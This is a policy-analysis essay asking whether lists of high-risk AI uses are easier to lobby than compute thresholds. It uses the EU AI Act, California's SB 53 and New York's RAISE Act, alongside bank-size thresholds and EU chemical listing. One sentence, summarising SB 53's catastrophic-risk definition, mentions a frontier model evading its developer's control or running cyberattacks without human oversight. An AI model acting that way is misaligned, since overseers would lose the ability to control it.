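# Are lists of high-risk AI uses easier to lobby than compute and capability thresholds?

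## How AI laws decide which systems face strict rules

AI laws place their heaviest duties, such as testing, documentation and incident reporting, on a small share of AI systems. Each law therefore needs a rule for its scope, meaning which systems, models or firms have those duties. Lawmakers have mainly used two designs. A list-based tier applies the strict rules to any system that matches an entry on a list of risky uses or products. A threshold design applies them once a measured quantity passes a set level, usually the training compute, which is the total amount of calculation used to make a model.

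The European Union's AI Act uses lists for AI systems that do particular jobs and a compute threshold for the large general-purpose models on which many such systems run. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover only the most advanced models, and both rely on a compute threshold. Companies have money at stake in which systems are covered, so they argue about the wording of list entries, and about the number used as a threshold and the conditions attached to it.

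### The AI Act's lists

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, although many of its duties start later. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the next level down, if they meet a long set of requirements. A third group of systems has only transparency duties, and the Act leaves the many remaining systems unregulated.

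The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes by which a system can become high-risk. The first is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entries, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, cover systems that target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates, or help decide on promotion and dismissal. A separate Annex III entry covers credit scoring.

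Several entries contain exclusions. The credit-scoring entry leaves out systems that detect financial fraud. The biometrics entry leaves out systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, and the elections entry leaves out tools that organise a campaign's logistics. A few words in one entry can therefore exempt a whole class of products from the strict rules.

Whether a system matches an entry depends on its intended purpose. According to the European Commission, this is the use the provider describes in its own documentation. The same software could be high-risk if sold to rank job applicants but not if sold to rank invoices. Even a system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk tier if its provider concludes under Article 6(3) that it poses no significant risk.

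The second route runs through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. It applies when an AI system is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI in a surgical robot is a typical case. Section A, in the current version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, contains eleven laws on products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in these products. Section B covers aviation, road vehicles, ships' equipment, railways and, since a 2026 amendment, machinery. Most of the Act does not apply to Section B products. The duties are supposed to arrive later, through changes to each product's own law.

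The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It also delayed the high-risk duties. Those for Annex III uses will start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for Annex I products will start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

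High-risk systems carry substantial duties, which the European Commission summarises as requirements for data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Providers must also run a quality management system, monitor their products after sale, and complete a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the requirements. Providers of systems for Annex III uses do this check themselves, except that biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

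### The compute thresholds

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a large model takes so many that laws state the total as a power of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of 10^25. Later rounds of training add to the total.

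The AI Act applies this measure to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Commission guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), though a model below that level can still qualify. The strict tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk and has a much higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as capturing the most advanced models, which at that time came from a handful of companies.

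Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the legal test for the tier is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the tier.

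The Commission can also apply the strict rules to a model that the presumption doesn't cover. It uses separate criteria to do this, which according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute. Officials can therefore use their judgement to exempt models above the European threshold or include models below it.

Providers in this tier must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. These duties have applied since August 2025. The first high-risk duties for listed uses will apply more than two years after that date.

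The American laws apply their thresholds more rigidly. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The law doesn't let developers rebut the classification of a model above that threshold or let officials designate a model below it. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

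SB 53 then divides developers by revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments for the public, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A company can therefore train a model far above 10^26 operations and still avoid most of the law's requirements if its revenue is below that threshold.

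The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same definitions as California's SB 53, including the 10^26 figure and the $500 million line, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version, which was less like California's law, in December 2025. She signed the amended one in March 2026, after bargaining that changed who was covered. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives the start dates as 1 January 2026 for SB 53 and 1 January 2027 for the RAISE Act.

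### Compute and capability are different triggers

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for these dangers because it is easy to measure and they expect models with more training to generally be more capable.

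Compute is a practical proxy because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas it can only test a model that already exists. SB 53 directs the state agency that reviews its definitions to consider how early and how simply a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on timing and simplicity, but it may be harder for outsiders to verify because developers hold most of the records.

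Lawmakers knew that compute was an imperfect proxy for danger. Recital 111 of the AI Act (as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) calls 10^25 an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with capability benchmarks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that policymakers be ready to replace the metric as well as the value. SB 53's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk too.

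A capability threshold applies once tests show that a model has a specified dangerous or advanced capability. For example, a law might impose strict duties on any model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon in a prescribed test, whether its training took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP.

People often confuse compute thresholds with capability thresholds. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". This matches the wording of Article 51, which makes capability the formal test, but the only number in that article is an amount of compute. SB 53 can cause similar confusion because it requires large frontier developers to define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Compute and revenue determine whether the law covers a developer, while the capability thresholds, which the developer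 chooses itself, govern what it does once covered. In everyday use, "capability-based" can therefore mean either a compute threshold or a capability threshold, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### What it means for a design to be vulnerable to lobbying

Lobbying is any attempt by a company, or by a trade association or consultant acting for it, to change what lawmakers or regulators decide. It includes private meetings, replies to public consultations, draft amendments, and research or advertising that industry pays for. It does not include avoidance, which means taking steps to stay outside an existing rule, such as ending a training run just below 10^25 FLOP or describing a product so that it matches no entry in Annex III. A firm may, however, lobby for a clause that later makes avoidance easy.

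Whether lobbying worked is also separate from whether it produced good policy. Suppose a banking association asks lawmakers to keep fraud detection out of the credit-scoring entry. The exclusion would save its members money, and the association might also be right that fraud detection rarely causes an honest person to be denied a loan. Officials may also have their own reasons for adopting a change that industry wanted, so a match between a request and an outcome is only weak evidence of influence. The evidence is stronger if officials changed course after the request or copied its wording.

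Lists and thresholds can be compared by how often attempts to narrow their scope succeed and how much each success excludes. The success rate is hard to measure because an objection that stops a proposal before it is published may leave no trace. An exclusion for fraud detection exempts one type of product, while raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would remove every model in between from the presumption, regardless of what it can do.

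The other two concern how visible a change is once made and how easily it can be reversed. Any reader can spot a new number in a statute, but it takes a specialist to work out which products a reworded definition of "safety component" no longer covers. The European Commission can reverse changes to some parts of the AI Act by delegated act, without a full new legislative procedure. Postponing the high-risk duties, however, took a new regulation from the Parliament and the Council, and undoing that would take another.

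A design can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, companies might win small exclusions from a list every year and still remove less from the strict rules in total than they would by getting a threshold raised once.

### Why chemicals and drugs are useful evidence

There has been plenty of lobbying over how to write AI laws, but there is very little experience of how they hold up over repeated revisions. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, New York's law has not taken effect, and no provider has yet had to meet Europe's duties for high-risk systems.

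Regulators of chemicals and drugs also decide which items face strict controls, often by naming them one at a time. They have decades of files showing what they proposed, how manufacturers responded and what they finally did. Drug regulators have long dealt with new substances that their lists do not name, a problem any AI list will face. Bommasani and colleagues similarly draw lessons for AI from the history of consumer products and energy.

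Chemicals and drugs are better evidence about how industry affects the decision to list something than about whether the listing will still fit a few years later. A substance stays the same after a regulator classifies it, but an AI system can change. Its developer can train it further, which is why SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward the compute total and requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model. A provider can also sell the system for a new purpose.

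## Who gains from lobbying over a list entry and who from lobbying over a number

A company that lobbies to narrow a law pays for its own campaign, but every other firm that escapes the law as a result also benefits. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s. Their work gives some reasons to expect more lobbying over lists than over numerical thresholds, and one strong reason to expect the opposite.

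### Small groups with large stakes

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) started from the fact that once a group wins a benefit such as a tariff or a tax loophole, all its members can enjoy it, whether or not they helped win it. In a large group, each member therefore does best by leaving the work to others, even if all of them want the same result.

Small groups can escape this problem. Suppose a campaign costs C, success is worth V to the whole group, and one firm would receive a fraction F of that value. The firm profits from paying for the whole campaign whenever F × V is greater than C. If the firms are equal, success must be worth more than five times the campaign's cost in a group of five, and more than 5,000 times the cost in a group of 5,000. Groups with one dominant member do especially well, because that member often has enough at stake to pay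 alone, while the smaller members benefit for free.

Most industries are small groups in this sense. Olson cited a count of 421 American trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole is a large group and has the usual difficulties of one. The National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to represent all American manufacturing, got about half its money from 5% of its members and often failed to stop laws it opposed. Olson concluded that single industries tend to win favours, while business in general loses on broad questions such as progressive taxation.

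Each entry in Annex III of the AI Act affects a distinct industry, like those Olson described. If lawmakers deleted the employment entry, companies that sell hiring software would get the whole saving and companies that sell credit scores would get none. Job applicants, who would lose protection, are a huge and scattered group. A compute threshold doesn't apply to one particular industry. Raising it helps developers whose models fall between the old threshold and the new one, while developers far above the new one keep all their duties.

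### Firms that want their rivals regulated

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) went further than Olson and argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. Later writers have found this too sweeping. A ProMarket retrospective lists the claim first among the article's weaknesses, and Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, in which rules can improve health or safety overall and still favour large firms over small ones.

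Stigler pointed out that firms often want the state to restrict their competitors, as butter producers wanted it to restrict margarine. One of his examples was a numerical limit on the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. By the early 1930s every American state had such a limit. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one.

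Stigler then compared weight limits across the states and found that they were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (so trucks were less of a threat to the railroads), and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The effect of road quality could reflect sensible concern about damage to weak roads. The effect of rail journeys is harder to explain without lobbying, which suggests that using a number does not protect a rule from pressure when a strong industry cares where the number is set.

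He also found that small firms do better in politics than their market share would suggest. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. A small AI developer just above a compute threshold might likewise get a sympathetic hearing that a much richer competitor would not get.

Organised opponents can delay rules that an industry wants. Most professions that Stigler studied served a scattered public, but veterinarians served livestock farmers, and states with many livestock were slower to grant veterinarians protective licences. Similarly, the employment entry in Annex III may be harder to delete than most because trade unions have a reason to defend it.

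### Precise rules, open standards and the timing of lobbying

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule in advance, as with a speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour. A court or an official decides the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, after the driver has acted. Rules take more work to write because someone must gather the information first. Standards take more work to follow and enforce because people must determine what they require in each case. Rules therefore tend to take less work overall when the same situation comes up often.

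Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from whether it is a rule or a standard. A compute threshold is a very simple rule, while Annex III is a detailed one. The Article 6(3) filter is closer to a standard, since it depends on whether a particular system poses a significant risk. Kaplow was writing about costs rather than lobbying, but the distinction between rules and standards suggests when firms will apply pressure. They have to contest a rule while lawmakers are drafting or revising it, whereas they can keep arguing over a standard for as long as officials are applying it.

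Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, built a mathematical model of lobbying that nearly fits the choice between a list and a number. Each party in the model carries out one risky activity and pays the full cost of any precautions it has to take, while everyone shares the benefit equally. Officials don't know the costs or benefits and believe what lobbyists tell them.

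Suppose officials write a separate rule for each activity, and lobbying has a moderate fixed cost. Each party then lobbies only over its own rule, always for weaker precautions, and nobody opposes it, so every rule ends up too lax. Under a single rule for all activities, a party that weakens its own required precautions also weakens those of everyone whose accidents might harm it. Parties that can take precautions cheaply may even lobby for a stricter rule. Total spending on lobbying also falls.

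A single rule fits each activity less well than a separate rule would, and its advantage shrinks the more the activities differ in what precautions cost. Mahoney and Sanchirico compare it to one speed limit for all drivers, which gives doctors and truckers no separate limits to argue over, even if some doctors should drive faster.

The comparison with AI law is imperfect. The AI Act applies much the same duties to all its listed uses, so industries mostly argue about whether they are on the list. The mathematics also assumes a large number of parties, and only a few companies train frontier models.

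### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a law lists eight high-risk uses, each with its own industry. The table shows how much each industry would save over five years if lawmakers deleted its entry, and how much of the saving would go to its largest firm. A successful campaign to delete an entry costs €4 million.

| List entry | Industry's saving (€ million) | Largest firm's share | Largest firm's saving (€ million) |
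|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Credit scoring | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| Exam marking | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Biometrics | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| Benefit claims | 12 | 25% | 3 |
| Insurance pricing | 48 | 25% | 12 |
| Border checks | 8 | 75% | 6 |
| Power grids | 32 | 25% | 8 |

Deleting the hiring entry saves the hiring industry €40 million. The other seven industries neither gain nor lose, so they have no reason to object. In every industry except benefit claims, the largest firm would profit even if it alone paid for a campaign to delete its industry's entry. The largest benefit-claims firm would save only €3 million, so it would need at least one other firm to share the cost.

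A second hypothetical law has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with six developers above it. Complying costs each developer €20 million over five years. Lawmakers are considering raising the threshold to 10^26. In this example, each developer that would no longer have to comply could cut its prices and take €2 million of business from each developer that still had to.

| Developer | Compute of its largest model (FLOP) | Saving on duties (€ million) | Business won or lost (€ million) | Total gain (€ million) |
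|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^25 | 20 | +6 | 26 |
| B | 5 × 10^25 | 20 | +6 | 26 |
| C | 9 × 10^25 | 20 | +6 | 26 |
| D | 2 × 10^26 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| E | 4 × 10^26 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| F | 8 × 10^26 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

A, B and C each have good reason to spend €4 million on lobbying for the rise in the threshold. But D, E and F would each lose €6 million from it, so any one of them could profitably spend €4 million to stop it. The hiring industry faced no such opponent. This result depends heavily on how closely the developers compete. If each developer freed by the rise took only €1 million from each of the others, D, E and F would lose €3 million apiece, and none of them would spend €4 million to fight the change alone.

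### Why a number may be easier to lobby after all

The same example can support the opposite conclusion. Raising the threshold a hundredfold, to 10^27, would exempt all six developers. Each would save €20 million, and none would lose business to a less regulated rival. Large and small developers would no longer be in conflict, and all six rich companies would share a goal. Olson's theory predicts that a group this small will organise easily. He thought a large firm with a political interest that no other firm shared was even better placed to lobby, because it would not have to share the benefit.

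One lobbying success also removes much more from a threshold tier than from a list. Industry would need eight victories to empty the list but only one to empty the threshold tier. Even the tenfold rise would exempt half of the developers in the tier, whereas deleting a list entry removes one use in eight.

The theory suggests that lobbyists will try to change lists more often than thresholds and meet less opposition, but that more will be at stake in each attempt to change a threshold. This doesn't settle which design is easier to lobby. The answer depends largely on whether the largest firms defend a threshold that their smaller competitors want to raise, and American banking offers a test of that.

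### The American bank-size threshold

After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which imposed stricter supervision on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. These banks had to hold more capital and more assets that they could sell quickly, undergo stress tests, and write "living wills", plans for winding the bank up if it fails. Asset size was a proxy for the danger that one bank's failure would damage the whole financial system, much as compute is a proxy for what an AI model can do.

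Critics called the size threshold for banks arbitrary, with some reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) explains that banks next to each other in a size ranking differ only slightly in size and vary in many other ways, so there is no obvious size at which a bank becomes dangerous. Richard Shelby, who chaired the U.S. Senate banking committee, complained at a hearing that a bank had little incentive to reduce its risks if it would stay above the threshold anyway.

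Congress considered two remedies. A House bill would have replaced the number with a qualitative assessment of each bank, in effect a standard instead of a rule (DiLorenzo, 2018). A Senate bill raised the number to $250 billion and became law in May 2018. It passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31 and the House by 258 to 159 (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Financial Services Regulatory Reform Legislation*, 2018).

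The change set more than one threshold. *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks* (Labonte, 2018) shows that most of the stricter requirements became automatic only at $250 billion, but supervisory stress tests stayed automatic from $100 billion. For banks between those two sizes, the Federal Reserve could still impose most of the continuing requirements if it thought they were needed for financial stability or the bank's safety.

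The banks between the old threshold and the new one lobbied, as the theory predicts. Slodysko and Sweet (2023), in *Hundreds of lobbyists pushed government to water down banking regulations*, report that midsize banks sought the higher threshold and that executives of Silicon Valley Bank lobbied for the rollback. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, pressed Congress and the Federal Reserve to regulate banks of its size less strictly. Companies and trade groups that named the bill in their disclosures spent more than $400 million on lobbying in 2017 and 2018, but most of that probably went on other issues, since Slodysko and Sweet put the campaign for the bill itself at tens of millions.

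In public, supporters presented the bill as relief for small community banks, which had never been near the $50 billion threshold but would benefit from the bill's other provisions. Senator Jon Tester of Montana, one of the Democrats who negotiated the bill, had 32 meetings with bankers from his state. Combining the two causes gave midsize banks allies who gained nothing from the new threshold. Raising a threshold can therefore attract much wider support than its savings alone would suggest.

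The largest banks did not behave like developers D, E and F in the example. A Reuters report summarised by ABI, the American Bankruptcy Institute, said they stood to gain little from the Senate bill. They asked the House to add changes that would help them too, instead of defending the old threshold against their smaller rivals. Executives from Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo met Tester on the day of the Senate vote on behalf of the American Bankers Association, which had helped lead the push for the bill. Firms that belong to the same association and expect to need each other's help later may prefer not to fight over one number.

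Some banks below the old threshold also stood to gain. Fox reported in *Will new banking law drive deals* that bankers expected more mergers, because a regional bank could now grow past $50 billion without taking on the heavier duties. An AI developer that plans to train a larger model next year has the same kind of interest in a higher compute threshold, even if none of its existing models reaches the current threshold.

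The lobbying continued after the law passed. American Banker's *Regional banks' reg relief triumph gives way to new battle* describes regional banks lobbying the Federal Reserve, mostly in private, over how it would treat banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. In 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed its requirements for many of these banks.

### How far the higher threshold explains the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

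Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review says that the bank's parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed. That was more than four times the old threshold but still below the new one. The bank had put deposits, most of them above the insured limit, into long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose. The review linked the failure directly to poor management of these risks.

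It also criticised the looser rules, but cautiously. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes it as saying that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

The best evidence for that judgement concerns the liquidity coverage ratio, a rule that makes banks hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve, as quoted by the blog Jabberwocking, estimated that under the pre-2019 rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the required assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. Had those rules still applied, the bank would presumably have had to make up the shortfall. The 2019 rules exempted it from the ratio until its short-term wholesale funding reached $50 billion, which happened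 in December 2022. The Federal Reserve notes that only a reduced version of the ratio would then have applied, starting in late 2023, and that the bank would have met it.

Others doubt that the old rules would have helped much. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the liquidity rules were not necessarily designed to catch this kind of trouble and treated some of the assets and liabilities involved quite favourably. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* objects to blaming the 2018 law at all and puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate increases.

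The higher threshold probably made the bank weaker, but there is no good evidence that it caused the failure. It was also only part of the change, because the 2018 law still allowed the Federal Reserve to apply stricter liquidity rules to the bank once it passed $100 billion, and the Federal Reserve had chosen not to.

### What the theory predicts for chemicals, drugs and AI

If Olson is right about small groups, most attempts to shorten a list would come from the industry behind a single entry, and other listed industries would neither help nor object. Makers of a chemical would fight its listing hardest when only a few firms produce it, while makers of a substitute may support the listing. Under the AI Act, industries would make separate, narrow requests, such as the one that moved machinery to Section B, rather than campaign jointly against Annex III. The 2026 postponement is some evidence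 against this view, because it helped every listed industry at once.

Pressure to raise a compute threshold should come mainly from developers just above it or about to reach it. Mistral, a French developer much smaller than its American rivals, is an obvious candidate. The largest developers should show little interest in a modest rise, although the banking case suggests that they will more often ask for something extra than defend the existing number. If the largest developers lead the campaigns for a rise, the threshold does not divide the industry as expected, and the argument that a few rich firms share a common goal explains the lobbying better.

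Lobbying should produce frequent, small changes to lists and rare, large changes to thresholds. Many failed attempts to change lists, or repeated easy increases in thresholds, would contradict this prediction. Where a law lets officials make exceptions, companies can be expected to keep lobbying those officials after it passes, whether it uses a list or a threshold.

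## Getting a chemical onto a list: what industry pressure changes

The European Union has been adding dangerous industrial chemicals to an official list since 2008. Its chemicals agency publishes who proposed each one, who commented and how the proposal ended, so there is a long record of what happens when manufacturers object. They object often and nearly always lose. But for almost half of the chemicals on the list in 2020, no company was making or importing significant quantities in Europe. Industry pressure may therefore matter most earlier, when governments choose which chemicals to propose.

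### How the EU lists a chemical

The law behind the list is REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which entered into force in 2007. It covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance there each year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

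Listing is reserved for a much smaller group, called substances of very high concern. These include chemicals that cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, and chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. A substance can also qualify if it raises an equivalent level of concern, as some hormone-disrupting chemicals do.

Coria (2019), in *Political Economy of Listing of Substances of Very High Concern*, describes the procedure. A national government, or ECHA acting for the European Commission, announces that it intends to propose a substance. It then submits a dossier on the substance's hazards, volumes, uses and possible alternatives. ECHA publishes the dossier, and anyone may comment within 45 days.

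If nobody challenges the proposal, the substance goes onto the Candidate List. Otherwise, a committee with one representative per member state considers the comments. If the committee agrees unanimously, the substance joins the list. If it does not, the Commission decides, so one opposed government can delay a listing but cannot veto it.

The Candidate List requires suppliers to pass on safety information, answer consumers' questions, and notify ECHA if their products contain more than a tonne of a listed substance a year, but it does not ban anything. The serious consequences come with the Authorisation List, which includes only substances already on the Candidate List. ECHA gives priority to candidates with persistent and toxic properties, widespread uses or high volumes. The Commission makes the final choice after a second consultation.

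Once a substance is on the Authorisation List, companies must stop using it by a set date unless the Commission authorises a particular use. The applicant has to show that it controls the risks adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists.

### Which chemicals reach the list

Coria and two co-authors published a statistical study of the results in 2022. By February 2020, companies had registered 22,425 substances under REACH. The Candidate List contained 303 and the Authorisation List 86, although ECHA had predicted in 2013 that the law would deal with about 1,500 substances of very high concern.

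The three researchers used logistic regression to find out what set the listed chemicals apart. This method estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of an outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) while the other characteristics stay the same. The characteristics were two scores for health and environmental hazards, the volume that companies made or imported, the number of EEA countries in which they did so, and how often the substance appeared in toxicology journals.

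They also compared the Candidate List with two lists that were drawn up by experts and have no legal consequences for manufacturers: the SIN ("Substitute It Now") list of 999 substances, from the Swedish-based non-profit ChemSec, and the Swedish Chemicals Agency's PRIO list of 1,938. Companies have less reason to lobby over these lists, which therefore give some idea of what a list might look like with less political pressure.

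Compared with all registered substances, a chemical with the highest possible score for cancer, mutation and reproductive harm had odds of being listed 184 times higher than one with the lowest score. The odds for a substance with no publications were 46 times lower than for a very well-studied one. The largest effect came from the number of EEA countries where companies made or imported the substance. If companies in every country did, the odds were 520 times lower than if companies in none did.

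That last figure compares the two ends of the model's scale, and few chemicals come from every country in Europe. It also holds volume constant, although a chemical that nobody makes or imports cannot have the same volume as one that everybody does. Differences within the normal range are much smaller. The model uses the square root of the number of countries, so if the maximum is 30, the same estimate implies that, compared with a substance from no country, the odds are about three times lower for a substance from one country and about 13 times lower for a substance from five.

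The comparisons with the expert lists are also less dramatic. Substances on the Candidate List had smaller volumes than others on the SIN list but came from more countries. Compared with the PRIO list, they had larger volumes, and the number of countries made no clear difference. If governments avoided widely used chemicals, substances from more countries should have been less likely to be listed in all three comparisons. This was true only in the comparison with the full register, where 21,761 of the 22,425 substances were on none of the three lists of hazardous chemicals.

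A simple count is more persuasive than the regression. Of the 303 substances on the Candidate List, 144 had no registered maker or importer in the EEA, and neither did 36 of the 86 on the Authorisation List, where a listing costs companies much more. Either those substances had already left the European market or companies had never sold them there in quantities that required registration. Listing them may have done some good, but it cannot have removed much from the market.

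### Pressure on what gets proposed

Only about 6% of proposals to list a substance have failed, either because the proposer withdrew the proposal or the substance did not qualify. The committee has nearly always been unanimous. Lobbying against a listing looks like a waste of money if we consider only these numbers.

Industry does try to prevent listings. Coria counted 3,214 comments on 195 substances up to February 2019, an average of about 16 each. Companies and trade associations wrote almost half of them. Only about 8.5% of their comments supported the listing, compared with about 90% of those from public authorities, campaign groups and academics. Substances with a registered maker or importer in Europe attracted about ten critical comments each, and those without one attracted about four.

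Industry influence can be strong even when few proposals fail, because governments may avoid proposals that industry would oppose. Preparing a dossier takes work, and a government gains little from it if the proposal fails. Coria therefore checked whether member states proposed substances that their own companies made or imported. Of the 155 dossiers member states had submitted, 104 were for substances that no company in the proposing country made or imported. All 27 dossiers from Austria, Norway and Denmark were for such substances.

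These figures are weaker evidence than they look. About 80% of the proposed substances each came from at most five countries, so a government chosen at random would usually have had no company with a stake either. German companies made or imported 22 of the 49 substances Germany proposed, and Dutch companies made or imported ten of the 18 the Netherlands proposed. More suspiciously, some countries with large chemical industries barely took part. Spain submitted one dossier and Italy none.

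Coria also found that 65 of the 216 proposals (30%) concerned substances that no company had registered in the EEA. She suggests that governments were picking "low-hanging" fruit, meaning chemicals with well-known hazards and few defenders. This would explain why industry loses most of the arguments that reach the committee, since governments would already have dropped the proposals it would have fought hardest.

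Official targets may also have encouraged officials to start with the easy chemicals, because the Commission wanted 136 substances on the Candidate List by the end of 2012. ECHA had prepared only two dossiers in 2009 and 11 in 2011, but it prepared 42 in 2012, and the total reached 138. The jump shows that the list had been short partly because ECHA had prepared few dossiers, which has little to do with lobbying.

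Governments do sometimes propose listing chemicals that their own industries use. In late 2010, the public became alarmed after formamide, which can harm reproduction, was found in children's foam puzzle mats. Germany proposed listing it even though companies there made or imported it. In Coria's review of such cases, most involved either a cancer risk to the public or exposure of children.

The files don't record proposals that governments considered and abandoned, so nobody can say how many dangerous chemicals industry pressure kept off the list. Uses that the Commission decides not to propose for Annex III of the AI Act will also go unrecorded.

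### Listing a chemical to keep it out

Coria and her co-authors offer another explanation for why the list includes the 144 substances that no one in Europe makes or imports. When regulators restrict one substance, manufacturers may switch to a close relative that is just as harmful and not yet listed. Governments can prevent this by listing the relative before anyone starts using it.

Phthalates, which make plastic flexible, fit this explanation well. Some phthalates not made in Europe would be cheap replacements for those REACH already controls. Germany proposed listing several of them. German firms had invested in phthalate-free alternatives and stood to gain if the cheaper chemicals stayed out of Europe. The listings could have protected both the public and German industry, and it is hard to tell which purpose mattered more.

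An older example of a firm that wanted regulation is the German company Henkel. In the 1970s, when scientists linked phosphates in laundry detergent to the overgrowth of algae in lakes, Henkel developed a phosphate-free detergent and lobbied for controls. Germany required manufacturers to halve phosphates by 1984, and by 1989 Henkel's product had helped drive phosphate detergents off the German market. Henkel stood to gain from restrictions on a competing product, as butter producers did with margarine, so industry pressure can lengthen a list as well as shorten it.

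Both explanations are probably true of some substances. The 2022 study cannot separate them because it measures which chemicals governments listed, not why. Germany and Sweden accounted for almost half of the dossiers on substances that nobody made or imported in the EEA. Both countries have long supported strict chemical rules and would have had reasons to propose these substances under either explanation.

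Coria also found more industry comments on substances with more registered companies, which doesn't fit neatly with Olson's theory of small groups. That theory would predict the strongest resistance from industries with only a few firms. Some of the difference arises because more firms can send more letters. But when companies use a chemical in 20 countries, 20 governments also have a reason to hesitate before listing it, which may protect the chemical better than a determined campaign by one manufacturer.

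### Two treaties with different voting rules

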